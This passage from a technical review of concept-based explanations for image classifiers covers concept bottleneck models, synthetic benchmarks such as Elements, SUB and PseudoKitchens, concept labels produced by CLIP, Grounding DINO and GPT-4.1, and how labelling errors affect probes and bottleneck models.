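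The measurements were less clear than the pictures. At best, slightly under 40% of the evidence fell inside the areas radiologists had outlined. The full dataset gave better results for most findings, but a restricted version did better for "lung opacity". Furby and colleagues suggest that a model that uses one area for everything will score well on whichever finding is there. CheXpert's training labels also contain errors, because a program extracted them from written reports.

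### A misleading explanation in Elements

Co-occurring concepts also affect explanations of networks that were not built around concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but they can also be other colours. In the third, all triangles are red and no other shape is.

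The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were nearly as similar as two CAVs trained for the same concept. The CAV for "red" also contained "not blue" and "not green", because each element has only one colour.

One of the classes was "striped triangles", which depends only on texture and shape. In the first version, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores in several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. Nicolson and colleagues call the score for "red" misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so is unlikely to use colour.

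That argument is incomplete. In the second version, everything red is a triangle, so a network could treat red as additional evidence and still classify every such image correctly. One could test this directly by generating striped red squares, which the network has never seen, and checking whether its score for "striped triangles" rises. The TCAV score alone cannot show whether the network uses red or the vector for "red" partly represents triangles.

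### Birds with one attribute replaced

SUB, released by Bader and colleagues in 2025, contains 38,400 generated images of birds. Each shows a known species with one attribute replaced, such as the colour of its wings. A bottleneck model trained on CUB should detect the new attribute and not the old one. If the model infers attributes from the species, it will predict the old one instead.

Alshami and colleagues tested six types of bottleneck model on SUB. All had been trained on CUB.

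| Model | New attribute detected | Old attribute correctly reported as absent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 28% | 61% |
| CEM | 33% | 52% |
| AR-CBM | 34% | 50% |
| SCBM, amortised | 34% | 52% |
| SCBM, global | 31% | 51% |
| MCBM | 33% | 59% |

Alshami and colleagues note that all six models detect the new attribute less often than random guessing would. That comparison is a little unfair because most attributes are rare, so a cautious model will usually answer "no". Adding the two columns is more informative. A model that ignored the image and answered "yes" 30% of the time would score 30% in the first column and 70% in the second, for a total of 100%. The six models total between 82% and 92%. The ordinary bottleneck model reports the old attribute, which is gone, in 39% of images, but reports the new one, which is present, in only 28%.

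This agrees with evidence from real photographs that models trained on CUB often recognise the species instead of the named part. But when an attribute is changed, the models stop predicting the species' usual attribute at least half of the time. They may have detected some of the changes, or they may have failed to recognise the species in an unfamiliar kind of image. Testing them on generated birds with ordinary attributes would help to separate these explanations.

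### Kitchens with hidden ingredients

Hill and colleagues created PseudoKitchens with Blender, a 3D graphics program. The task is to identify one of ten recipes from the ingredients in a kitchen. Banana bread, for example, requires butter, sugar, egg, flour and a banana, while a smoothie requires milk, yoghurt and a random selection of fruit. The dataset has 29 ingredients and five kitchen layouts, with varied lighting, surfaces and camera positions.

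Some ingredients are out of view or behind other objects. The labels cover only visible ingredients and their locations, so a hidden banana is not labelled as present. This avoids CUB's problem with hidden tails and requires no human labelling. Unseen ingredients also make the task harder, because one of them may be what distinguishes two recipes. An ordinary network identified 67% of the recipes, and two standard types of bottleneck model identified 66%.

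Methods that avoid concept labels did much worse. Label-free concept bottleneck models, which get their concepts from language models and image-text models, found no usable concepts. Post-hoc bottleneck models, which add concepts to a trained network, identified 16% of the recipes when Hill and colleagues supplied only the names of the ingredients, compared with 10% for guessing. On the animals of AwA2, the same two methods had reached 94% and 95%.

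Concepts can be correlated even when their labels are exact. Mince and chilli peppers occur only in the chilli recipe, so the program always places them together. A network can learn to tell them apart only from images in which one of them is hidden.

### Robots and Sudoku

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) reviewed 123 papers on bottleneck models and found that 72 used CUB. In *Measuring What Matters*, they argue that such datasets make it hard to tell whether a failure comes from the model or from the data. They also question how useful it is to correct a concept when nothing depends on the answer. Their two benchmarks therefore represent the practical uses of helping an expert decide and doing routine work without an expert.

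The task in the first is to classify a cartoon robot as a "Glorp" or a "Drent". A robot has nine body parts with two main forms each, such as a square or round head. Feet can be pointy or flat, and each form has five subtypes. The researcher sets the rule that connects the parts to the type of robot, and can change how common each part is, how visible it is and how accurate its labels are.

In the main experiment, the robots in the training images had only six of the ten foot subtypes. One model learned the seven concepts in the rule, including whether the feet were pointy. Another learned the concepts an annotator might list after seeing the training robots, with a separate concept for each of the six subtypes. A third learned the same concepts using labels from CLIP. An ordinary network was 88% accurate.

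| Concepts and labels | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the rule, true labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Annotator's list, true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Annotator's list, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |

With the right concepts, a user who corrects mistakes can make the bottleneck model more accurate than the ordinary network. This doesn't happen with the annotator's list, which lacks the foot subtype of about 40% of the test robots. For these robots, all six foot concepts are correctly "no", so these concepts don't show whether the feet are pointy. After all corrections, the model was right for 77% of these robots and 92% of the others. Three more complex architectures, which can pass on information beyond the listed concepts, did not outperform the ordinary network either.

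The last row is stranger, because giving the model the true concept values made it much less accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced the model's scores with its own yes-or-no answers, without correcting any of them, and accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had relied on information leaked through the exact scores, and any correction removed that information.

The average accuracy of the person or system making corrections can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model that looked at the image, and both were right about 80% of the time. With the model that used the right concepts, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would bring, and the language model's achieved 11%. The language model was no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often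 needed correcting.

The Sudoku benchmark asks whether a completed puzzle is valid. The 27 concepts are the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks, each of which must contain every digit from 1 to 9. A puzzle is valid only if all 27 are correct, so one mistaken concept is enough to reject a valid puzzle. If each detector is wrong with probability *ε* and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

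1 − (1 − *ε*)²⁷

Raising the concept error rate from 1% to 3% increases the share of puzzles with at least one mistake from 24% to 56%.

Skirzyński and colleagues let each model leave uncertain puzzles to a person, and required 99% accuracy on the rest. With clear images, the standard bottleneck model handled 80% of the puzzles by itself, and the ordinary network only 3%. When they reduced each square from 50 pixels across to 10, the bottleneck model's share fell to 59%, although each detector's accuracy fell by only a few percentage points.

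### Do the results apply to photographs?

Generated images may be too simple to predict what happens with photographs. A playing card changes only in position, while bananas, birds and lungs also vary in appearance. Real datasets also usually contain several correlations, as Heidemann and colleagues acknowledge, but they tested their weighting method with only one correlated pair. Their tests also gave conflicting results for the digits 1 and 2 on traffic signs. The accuracy comparison suggested a problem with the 2, but removing the 1 from the image barely changed the prediction for either digit. They suspect more complicated correlations, which comparing two concepts at a time would miss.

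The size of an effect can also change from one dataset to another. When the combinations varied, 70% to 80% of the evidence lay in the right place in the card dataset, but never more than 40% did on chest X-rays. These figures are not directly comparable, because the card figure includes only evidence on the three cards, while the X-ray figure includes evidence across the whole image. Still, no one could have predicted the X-ray figure from the card figure.

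Several failures appear in both generated and real images. Correlated concepts reduced accuracy on CUB, as experiments with drawn shapes had suggested. Skirzyński and colleagues found that, on two real datasets, models with automatically labelled concepts also lost accuracy after corrections. Nicolson and colleagues found conflicts between layers for 14% of the combinations of concept and class in ImageNet and 23% of those in Elements.

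Skirzyński and colleagues intend their benchmarks for diagnosing models rather than ranking them. They expect a result to apply to a real task if the same mechanism is involved. For example, checking whether a form is complete resembles checking a Sudoku, because one missing answer makes the whole form invalid. They expect the exact accuracies to be too optimistic for real tasks.

Hill and colleagues' results support this caution about rankings. The post-hoc bottleneck model scored two points below the standard one on AwA2 (95% against 97%) but 50 points below it on PseudoKitchens. The generated images revealed a weakness that the AwA2 photographs did not, probably because whole animals are much easier to recognise than small ingredients on a crowded worktop. A user who wants to know how the method will perform on photographs of real kitchens still has to label some.

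## Concept labels made by other models, 2022 to 2026

The alternative to labelling photographs by hand is to have another model label them. CLIP made this practical because it can score a photograph for a concept from the concept's name alone. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that OpenAI trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors. To find out how well a photograph *x* matches the phrase "a red head", one multiplies the two vectors:

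score = *E*ᵢ(*x*) · *E*ₜ("a red head")

This takes little compute because each photograph and each phrase goes through its encoder only once. The result is a graded score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a concept counts as present.

Post-hoc bottleneck models, introduced in 2022, could already use these scores, but only if the network under study was CLIP's own image encoder. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction and used a language model to choose the concepts.

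### The label-free pipeline

The process starts from the names of the classes. For each class, Oikarinen and colleagues prompted the language model GPT-3 to list the most important features for recognising it, the things most often seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the features included "flippers" and "a diving tank". Five filters then shortened the combined list. This is what they removed for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, starting from 177 concepts:

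| Reason for removal | Number removed | Examples | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Too similar to a class name | 10 | "car", "animal" | 164 |
| Too similar to another concept | 10 | "4 wheels" (alongside "four wheels") | 154 |
| No images with high CLIP scores | 7 | "legs", "passengers" | 147 |
| Network cannot reproduce the CLIP scores | 5 | "a wheel", "a house" | 142 |

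Before applying the last filter, Oikarinen and colleagues fit a weighted sum of the network's features for each concept, so that it rises and falls with CLIP's scores across the training images. To measure the match, they standardise both sets of numbers, cube them and take their cosine similarity. An image three standard deviations above average then counts as 27, and an image one standard deviation above as 1, so the fit depends mainly on the images with the strongest scores. If the similarity on held-out images is below 0.45, they drop the concept. A final layer then predicts the class, using only 25 to 35 concepts per class.

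The filters remove concepts that CLIP fails to recognise as well as concepts that are absent. For example, "legs" almost certainly appear in CIFAR-10, which has many images of horses, deer and dogs.

For ImageNet, the pipeline produced 4,505 concepts. Labelling all 1.3 million training images by hand for every concept would take almost six billion judgements. Oikarinen and colleagues labelled the images and trained their model in at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor (GPU). The model classified 72.0% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the original network. On CUB, it reached 74.3% without using any of the dataset's concept labels, compared with 76.7% for the original network.

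High class accuracy is weak evidence that the concept scores are right, though. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that even random concepts can preserve it. Suppose a network has *d* features, and each of *k* "concepts" is a random mixture of them. The expected squared error in reproducing a linear classifier with weights *w* is then at most

*λ* ‖*w*‖² (1 − *k*/*d*)

as long as *k* is below *d*, where *λ* is the largest variance of the features in any direction. At *k* = *d* the error is zero, so a network with 512 features needs only 512 meaningless concepts. Restricting each class to a few concepts, as the label-free model does, makes this harder but does not rule it out.

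A user study tested the concepts more directly. For each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts, three people saw the ten highest-scoring images and rated whether the concept's name described them. They agreed or strongly agreed that it did in 76% of cases, compared with 65% for ordinary units in the original network, which an automatic method had named. Four of the paper's authors also rated a sample without knowing which model each unit came from, and were more critical of both models. The study covers only the top ten images per concept, so it does not measure how many examples the model missed.

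### Boxes drawn by a detector

CLIP gives one score for the whole image. To locate concepts, Srivastava and colleagues used Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a list of phrases and draws a box around each thing that matches one, with a confidence value. They discarded low-confidence boxes and labelled a concept as present if at least one of its boxes remained. They dropped concepts that had no box in any image. They also cropped some training images to a single box, to train the model on the concept without its surroundings.

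Dropping concepts without bounding boxes was meant to remove those not visible in the images, but some remained. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) found "loud, rasping voice" and "a trackpad or mouse" among the remaining bird concepts, so the detector had presumably drawn confident boxes for both.

A segmenter such as SAM (Segment Anything) can turn a box into a mask, the same form of label as Broden's. *Graph Concept Bottleneck Models* (Xu, Weng and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Prasse and colleagues that builds collections of concepts from the output of large segmentation models. Machine-drawn masks would help test grounding, which CUB's keypoints allow only roughly, but a misplaced mask would make a well-grounded model appear poorly grounded.

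To save computing time, Srivastava and colleagues searched each image only for the concepts that the language model had listed for its class. If "red head" is on the list for a woodpecker but not for a finch, every finch with a red head gets the label "no". The labels therefore contain information about the class, much like CUB's class-level labels.

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza". The model was still nearly as accurate as an ordinary network, and only one or two concepts accounted, on average, for 95% of the contributions to a class score. Any phrase that can be positive for only one species works as another name for that species.

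When De Santis and colleagues searched every image for every concept instead, accuracy dropped, and the real concepts did slightly better than the random ones when each prediction used only a few concepts. But this removes the saving in computation, because the detector accepts only 256 tokens (short pieces of text) at a time, so a long list of concepts requires several passes over each image. The researchers estimate that labelling ImageNet this way would take about 300 GPU-days, and they did not attempt it.

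### Concepts found in the network first

A language model that knows only the class names may list concepts that the network does not use. De Santis and colleagues therefore begin with the network's own features. Their method, M-CBM, has four steps:

1. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reproduces the features through a hidden layer in which few units are active at once. On CUB, about 8 of the 512 hidden units are active for an average image. Each unit that is active often enough becomes a candidate concept.
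2. GPT-4.1, a model that accepts both text and images, receives ten images that activate the unit strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and ten that do not activate it. It proposes a name, such as "black mask across eyes". Concepts with nearly identical names are merged.
3. GPT-4.1 then labels about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not. Half of them activate the unit. It receives 25 images at a time in a grid, next to another grid of reference images.
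4. A bottleneck model learns the concepts from these labels, ignoring the images that have none.

In the third step, De Santis and colleagues label the images rather than use the unit's activation as the label, because the name is only a guess about what the unit detects. After relabelling, the concept is defined by how GPT-4.1 applies the name.

| Method | Images labelled | Cost for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
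| Label-free, with CLIP | all, for 4,505 concepts | up to 20 hours on one GPU, including training |
| Grounding DINO, without class lists | all, for every concept | about 300 GPU-days (estimate) |
| M-CBM, with GPT-4.1 | about 1,000 for each of 2,648 concepts | about $370 |

The M-CBM labels cost $0.14 per concept, and naming adds $0.02. De Santis and colleagues label less than 0.1% of ImageNet's image-concept pairs by choosing images in advance.

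With about five concepts accounting for each prediction, M-CBM correctly identified 73.7% of CUB's birds, compared with 69.1% for the detector without class lists and 58.1% for the label-free model. On ImageNet, M-CBM reached 72.2% and the label-free model 62.2%. With ten or more concepts per prediction on CUB, random names did about as well as the real ones, so only the results with few concepts are much use for judging the labels.

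Results depend heavily on the labelling model. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with InternVL3.5, which anyone can download, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. InternVL3.5's names were more generic, so more of them were merged, leaving only 1,768 concepts.

### Example images made from a prompt

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) generated new images meant to show each concept, rather than labelling existing photographs, using Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. Its hardest task was to explain a network that distinguishes five species of wild bee. An entomologist chose three visible features that separate the species, and these became prompts such as "smooth shiny dark brown bee".

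To explain a prediction, the method searches the generated images and some random images for the ten whose features are nearest to the photograph's. The explanation includes a concept if at least four of the ten show it. For example, if five show "fuzzy orange" and four show "smooth shiny dark brown", the explanation includes both, which is correct for the species *Andrena bicolor*.

A generated image gets its label from the prompt, so the label is wrong whenever the program draws something else. Chiaburu and colleagues note that prompting with the name "Andrena fulva" would produce a common honey bee, and that many of their images look distorted. They accept the distortions because they want to illustrate features rather than classes. For zebras, they used "white animal with black stripes" instead of "zebra".

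That prompt still closely describes a zebra, so the network may be responding to the body or the colours rather than the stripes. Image folders gathered by hand have the same weakness.

### Machine labels compared with human labels

Debole and colleagues tested three labelling models on datasets that already have reference labels. Precision is the share of a model's "yes" labels that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's "yes" labels that the model reproduces. Both are averages over the concepts.

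| Labelling model | 3dshapes: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

LLaVA, which answers questions about images, did no better than guessing on 3dshapes. Each image in that dataset has exactly 5 of the 42 concepts (a floor colour, a wall colour, an object colour, a size and a shape), so random "yes" labels would be right about 12% of the time.

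The excellent results on CUB are weaker evidence of concept recognition than they seem. The prompt for LLaVA began by naming the image's class, so LLaVA could reproduce CUB's class-level labels from what it had learned about the species, without using the image. Grounding DINO's results may also have depended on the class. If Debole and colleagues searched each photograph only for the concepts of its species, as Srivastava and colleagues do, almost any box would count as correct wherever it was. The pattern across the datasets fits this explanation, since the class determines every label in CUB but very few in 3dshapes, where the class records only whether the object is a red pill.

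CLIP's figures do not measure how well it labels a concept from its name alone. Debole and colleagues turned its vectors into yes-or-no labels by training a classifier for each concept, which itself requires labels.

Errors in the reference labels also limit the scores. A model that recognised baldness perfectly would have a measured recall of only about 57% on CelebA, because so many of the dataset's "bald" labels are wrong.

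De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with the original CUB workers, whose labels describe individual photographs. They used 293 of the 312 attributes, with 25 photographs for each attribute.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Agreement with the workers |
|---|---|
| Name of the attribute, 25 photographs at once | 65.9% |
| The same, plus 25 reference photographs | 69.5% |
| Reference photographs, one photograph at a time | 74.0% |

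Showing the photographs one at a time improved the labels but requires 25 times as many requests, which would raise the cost for ImageNet from $370 to $9,250. Some of the disagreement must come from the workers' own mistakes, so the disagreement figures are better for comparing prompts than for judging the model.

In a related test, GPT-4.1 reported the attribute in about 20% of the photographs that the workers said did not show it. At that error rate, most "yes" labels for a rare concept would be wrong. M-CBM partly avoids this by mostly labelling likely positives and an equal number of other images, so that true examples are less outnumbered.

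In the same test, De Santis and colleagues checked whether bad reference images mislead the model by replacing 5 of the 25 with photographs of a different attribute. The false alarm rate was 23% on new photographs with that other attribute and 20% on ordinary ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The test included only one such photograph per request, 293 in total, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

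All of these labelling models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so current error rates are probably lower.

### Which concepts fare worst

The comparisons average over many concepts, so the evidence about granularity is indirect. Properties that depend on a scale seem to be the hardest. Debole and colleagues called the sizes in 3dshapes "miniscule", "very small" and so on up to "enormous". A person who hadn't seen the whole range could not apply these words consistently either. Debole and colleagues suspect that the drawn images are the main problem, because they don't look like the photographs these models learned from. Both explanations may be right, since using a photograph should make "red floor" easy to label but not "slightly big object".

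Bird attributes such as "long tail" and "rufous crown" pose the same difficulty, which is partly why De Santis and colleagues added reference images.

Models also label small parts poorly. The filters removed "legs" and "a wheel" from the CIFAR-10 concepts, and the label-free method found no usable concepts among the ingredients in PseudoKitchens. Models probably label whole objects and scenes best, because captions usually name them.

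Language models can propose unusable concepts for specialist images, which is a problem even before labelling starts. For skin lesions, De Santis and colleagues found that language models proposed "warm to the touch", which no photograph can show, and "medical report", which was not in the data. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend using human labels, where available, for medical images.

### When one model's errors become another's ground truth

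The main objection to machine labels is that they are circular. If CLIP gives every woodpecker a high score for "a red head", including those without one, a bottleneck model trained on these scores will learn the mistake. If CLIP also labels the test images, the mistake counts as a correct answer. Similarly, *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) says that large collections of captioned images with boxes drawn by a detector can only be as good as the detector.

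On CUB, M-CBM's concept predictions have an average AUC of 90%, compared with 62% for the detector without class lists, but each method is tested against its own machine labels. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that a high score shows only that the concepts are consistent and learnable. The two tests may also differ in difficulty, because M-CBM labels images that activate its units especially strongly.

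Circularity is worse when the labelling model resembles the network under study. For CIFAR-10, Oikarinen and colleagues used a version of CLIP as the network and also used CLIP to score the concepts. If both models confuse deer with their usual forest background, no step in the pipeline will reveal the error.

Human labels contain errors too, as CelebA shows. Machine labels can help to find them, as in the audit of the cropped Broden images by Tokas and colleagues. But human errors are easier to reduce by having several people label each image. If five people label an image independently and each is wrong 20% of the time, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. Asking one model five times mostly repeats the same mistake, and asking five different models helps only if their mistakes differ.

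People can check a sample of the labels. If they examine 200 images that a model has labelled "yes" for one concept and find 160 correct, the precision is 80%, give or take about six percentage points. Estimating how many examples the model missed requires checking some "no" labels as well. Checking 200 images for each of the 4,505 ImageNet concepts would take about 900,000 judgements, but a user who wants to rely on a particular explanation needs to check only the few concepts in it. An average over all concepts would not be enough, because it can hide concepts whose labels are nearly always wrong.

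The human sample can also correct the labels. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, have experts label every concept on a small share of the images, then spread these labels to the rest. The method assumes that a model such as CLIP may score individual images badly and still place similar images close together. For each concept, a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also estimates its own uncertainty, predicts the label of a new image from the labelled images around it. The influence of a labelled image depends on its distance *r* from the new one:

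influence ∝ exp(−*r*² / 2*ρ*²)

where *ρ* is a length learned from the data. An image at distance *ρ* has about 61% of the influence of an identical one, and an image at 3*ρ* has about 1%. Where the labelled images are far away, the uncertainty is high, and the method uses this to choose which concepts an expert should label next.

With human labels on as little as 1% of the images, this method predicted concepts more accurately than models that relied on machine labels alone. That weakens the objection considerably, because people again set the standard of correctness. It helps less with rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 images are labelled, a concept with a base rate of 2% would appear in about two of the labelled images.

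## How many labels are needed and what labelling errors cost, measured in 2025

Careful labelling is slow, so a researcher with a fixed budget must choose between a few reliable labels and many doubtful ones. The right choice depends on how many examples a probe needs and how much harm wrong labels do. In 2025, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues measured both, after noting that people who use probes had mostly relied on intuition. Two other studies that year measured how wrong labels affect concept bottleneck models.

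### A few hundred examples per concept

The probing study covers eight networks trained on six datasets:

| Training images | Network | Concepts probed |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | vision transformer | 11 colours, shapes, patterns and textures |
| DeepFashion | ResNet101 | 11 clothing attributes, such as "hooded" |
| Places365 | ResNet50 | 10 kinds of animal and vehicle |
| CUB | ResNet50 | 11 bird attributes |
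| GTSRB | MobileNetV2 | 10 features of traffic signs |
| XTRAINS | three small VGGNets | 11 features of trains |

For each concept, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues trained five kinds of probe: two linear classifiers, a collection of decision trees, a neural network with one hidden layer of ten units, and a "mapping network", which also selects which of the original network's units to use. Every training and test set had equal numbers of images with and without the concept.

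For concepts relevant to the network's task, probe accuracy rose quickly and began to level off at about 200 training examples. With 250, the probes reached on average 97.3% of their best accuracy. This slightly overstates how much they had learned, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. For example, if a probe's best accuracy is 85%, 97.3% of that is 82.7%, which is 32.7 of the possible 35 points above chance, or 93%. The 250 examples equal only about 0.8% of the number of images used to train the networks.

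Irrelevant concepts, such as the pole that holds up a traffic sign, needed more examples and gave much lower accuracy. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that this is because a network is unlikely to keep information it doesn't need. The comparison covers only the traffic sign and train datasets, because the researchers treated every concept in the other four as relevant.

Network size had little effect on probe accuracy. On the traffic signs and trains, the largest versions of the networks raised it by 1.8%, and smaller versions lowered it by 3.9%.

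These numbers measure accuracy on images similar to the training images. A probe can reach its best accuracy with 250 examples and still rely on whatever usually appears with the concept, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found for objects.

### Reusing the network's training images

Researchers usually avoid training a probe on images the network was trained on, in case the network responds to them differently. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues varied the share of reused images from none to all, and the line they fitted to the results fell by at most about 0.4 percentage points, a drop that was not statistically significant. Reusing training images may therefore be an option when labelled images are scarce.

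However, they could run this test only on the traffic signs and trains, where the networks were 98% to 99% accurate on new images. Such networks probably respond to training images and new images in much the same way. The clothing network was only 60% accurate on new images, so it may have memorised more of its training set, and reuse could do more harm there.

### Relabelling eleven bird attributes

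De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues flipped some of the probes' training labels to measure the effect of random errors. With 20% of the labels flipped, accuracy fell by 9.3% on average, for example from 90% to about 82%. It fell much faster when more than 30% were flipped.

To study the effect of real errors, they also checked the original CUB labels, which single workers had given to each photograph. For each of 11 randomly chosen attributes, they drew up to 500 "present" and 500 "absent" labels from both the training and the test photographs, and relabelled them using a field guide. If an attribute was not visible, they marked it as absent, even for a species known to have it.

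Of the 5,361 "present" labels they checked, 1,808 (34%) were wrong, compared with 149 of the 5,549 "absent" labels (3%). The rates varied widely between attributes:

| Attribute | Wrong among "present" labels | Wrong among "absent" labels |
|---|---|---|
| White crown | 52% | 1% |
| Blue belly | 48% | 0% |
| Striped head | 47% | 12% |
| Yellow belly | 30% | 3% |
| Hooked seabird bill | 20% | 4% |

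Averaged over the 11 attributes, 18.2% of the checked labels were wrong, and 93.4% of the errors were false positives. Neither figure applies to CUB as a whole, because about half of the checked labels were "present", compared with only about 7% of the labels for these attributes in the full dataset. Weighting the error rates to match the full dataset gives an overall error rate of about 5%. False positives make up only about half of these errors, because there are so many "absent" labels that even a small error rate among them produces many missed attributes.

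The balanced figures are the relevant ones for probes, because researchers usually train probes on balanced sets. In a set of 125 CUB photographs labelled "white crown", about 65 will not show a white crown.

### Why one-sided errors hurt more

Probes that used the original CUB labels were 13.1% less accurate than probes that used the corrected ones. Randomly flipping labels caused a smaller drop of 9.3%, although the error rate was slightly higher. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the difference to the errors in the original labels being mostly in one direction.

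A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose 100 photographs taken from a poor angle look alike to the probe, and a yellow belly is visible in 40 of them. The probe has to give all 100 the same answer, so it learns the more common label. In both of the faulty versions below, 20 labels are wrong:

| Labels | "Yes" | "No" | Probe's answer | Photographs it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 40 | 60 | no | 60 |
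| 20% flipped at random | 44 | 56 | no | 60 |
| 20 false positives | 60 | 40 | yes | 40 |

Random flips change labels in both directions, so their effects mostly cancel out. False positives are all errors in the same direction and can change the majority label, so the probe starts to report the concept in doubtful images that don't contain it. More photographs of the same kind would reduce the harm from random errors but not from false positives.

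The 13.1% is weaker evidence for this effect than it looks, because de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues used the original labels for testing as well as training. If a probe is right about 90% of images, and 18.2% of the test labels are wrong in a way unrelated to the probe's mistakes, its measured accuracy will be 0.9 × 0.818 + 0.1 × 0.182, or about 75%. That is 16% lower than 90%, even though the probe is as good as before. Testing the same probes on the corrected labels would show how much the training errors harmed them.

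### Random errors in bottleneck models

A bottleneck model depends on many concepts at once, so errors can do more damage. Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, took the class-level labels of CUB and AwA2 as correct and flipped each training label with a fixed probability. In their main experiments, they trained the two stages separately, so both the stage that predicts concepts and the stage that turns concepts into a class learned from faulty labels. These are the results for CUB:

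| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | Species accuracy after correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

AwA2 was more robust, but flipping 40% of the concept labels still reduced class accuracy from 86.5% to 41.9%. Flipping the class labels instead did little harm.

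As the last column shows, with 40% of the labels flipped, a user could correct every concept and still get worse results than from the original model with no corrections. This is because the second stage has learned the wrong connections between concepts and species. Models trained on faulty labels were also more sensitive to users' mistakes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) suggests that models can be built to tolerate such mistakes. When simulated users gave wrong answers 20% of the time on CUB, a model that allowed for these errors had an AUC of 93.7%, while other models reached at most 84.0%.

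The concept accuracies in the table look reassuring mainly because most concepts are absent from most birds. Suppose 250 of 5,000 training photographs show a concept. Flipping 20% of the labels leaves 200 correct "present" labels and adds 950 false ones, so 83% of the "present" labels are wrong. In a balanced set, flipping 20% of the labels would make only 20% of the "present" labels wrong. This is probably one reason random errors harmed the bottleneck models so much more than they harmed the probes.

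Park and colleagues found that the damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which they call susceptible. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% for these concepts and 98.6% for the rest. They suspect that the susceptible concepts have more ambiguous meanings, but ambiguity would not push accuracy on a yes-or-no question below 50%. More likely, the model had learned to answer "no" nearly every time, which is right for the features a species lacks and wrong for those it has. That would also explain why, for 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the most influence on the class were all susceptible.

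### Accurate classes from wrong concepts

Training both stages together gives a very different result. With 40% of CUB's concept labels flipped, a jointly trained model still identified 50.1% of the birds, but its concept accuracy was only 57.3%. On AwA2, class accuracy was 81.7% and concept accuracy was 57.4%. The class labels were correct, so the model could still learn to leak class information through its concept scores. Checking only class accuracy on AwA2 would hardly reveal that the explanations had become almost worthless.

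Consistent errors are even harder to notice. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to describe each CUB species using the dataset's own list of concepts. Its labels had only 21.8% similarity to the existing ones. Yes-or-no labels would agree more often than that by chance, so the figure probably counts only concepts marked as present. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the birds, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the original labels. All photographs of a species had the same labels, so the model could use them as a code for the species. For example, it could still recognise cardinals if every cardinal in the training set were labelled "blue".

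### A more robust way of training

As a remedy, Park and colleagues use sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing training method that looks for weights *w* at which the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stays low even after a small change *ε*:

minimise over *w*: max loss(*w* + *ε*), for ‖*ε*‖ ≤ *ρ*

At each step, the method moves the weights a distance *ρ* in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the update there, and applies it to the original weights. Solutions that depend on fitting a few mislabelled images tend to get much worse after such a move, so the method favours other solutions.

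The method raised species accuracy on CUB from 50.3% to 54.2% with 20% of the labels flipped, and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. With no labels flipped, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.0%, a gain similar to that at 20%. The method therefore seems to improve training in general and does little to repair the damage from wrong labels.

The other half of the remedy, having users correct the concepts the model is least sure of, made a much bigger difference. With 20% of the labels flipped and ten corrections per image, species accuracy was 62.1% when the concepts were chosen at random and 82.0% when the most uncertain were chosen. Adding sharpness-aware training raised the 82.0% to 85.1%. With 40% flipped, the combination reached only 12.4%. As in other tests on CUB, the corrections partly reveal the species, so real users would probably achieve less.

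### Treating a label as the better of two answers

*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed the training objective by adapting a method that trains language models on pairs of answers, one of which people prefer. For each concept, the bottleneck model randomly samples a "yes" or "no" according to its current predicted probability. It shifts towards the label only if the sampled answer differs from it. This assumes that the label is better than the model's answer, but not necessarily correct.

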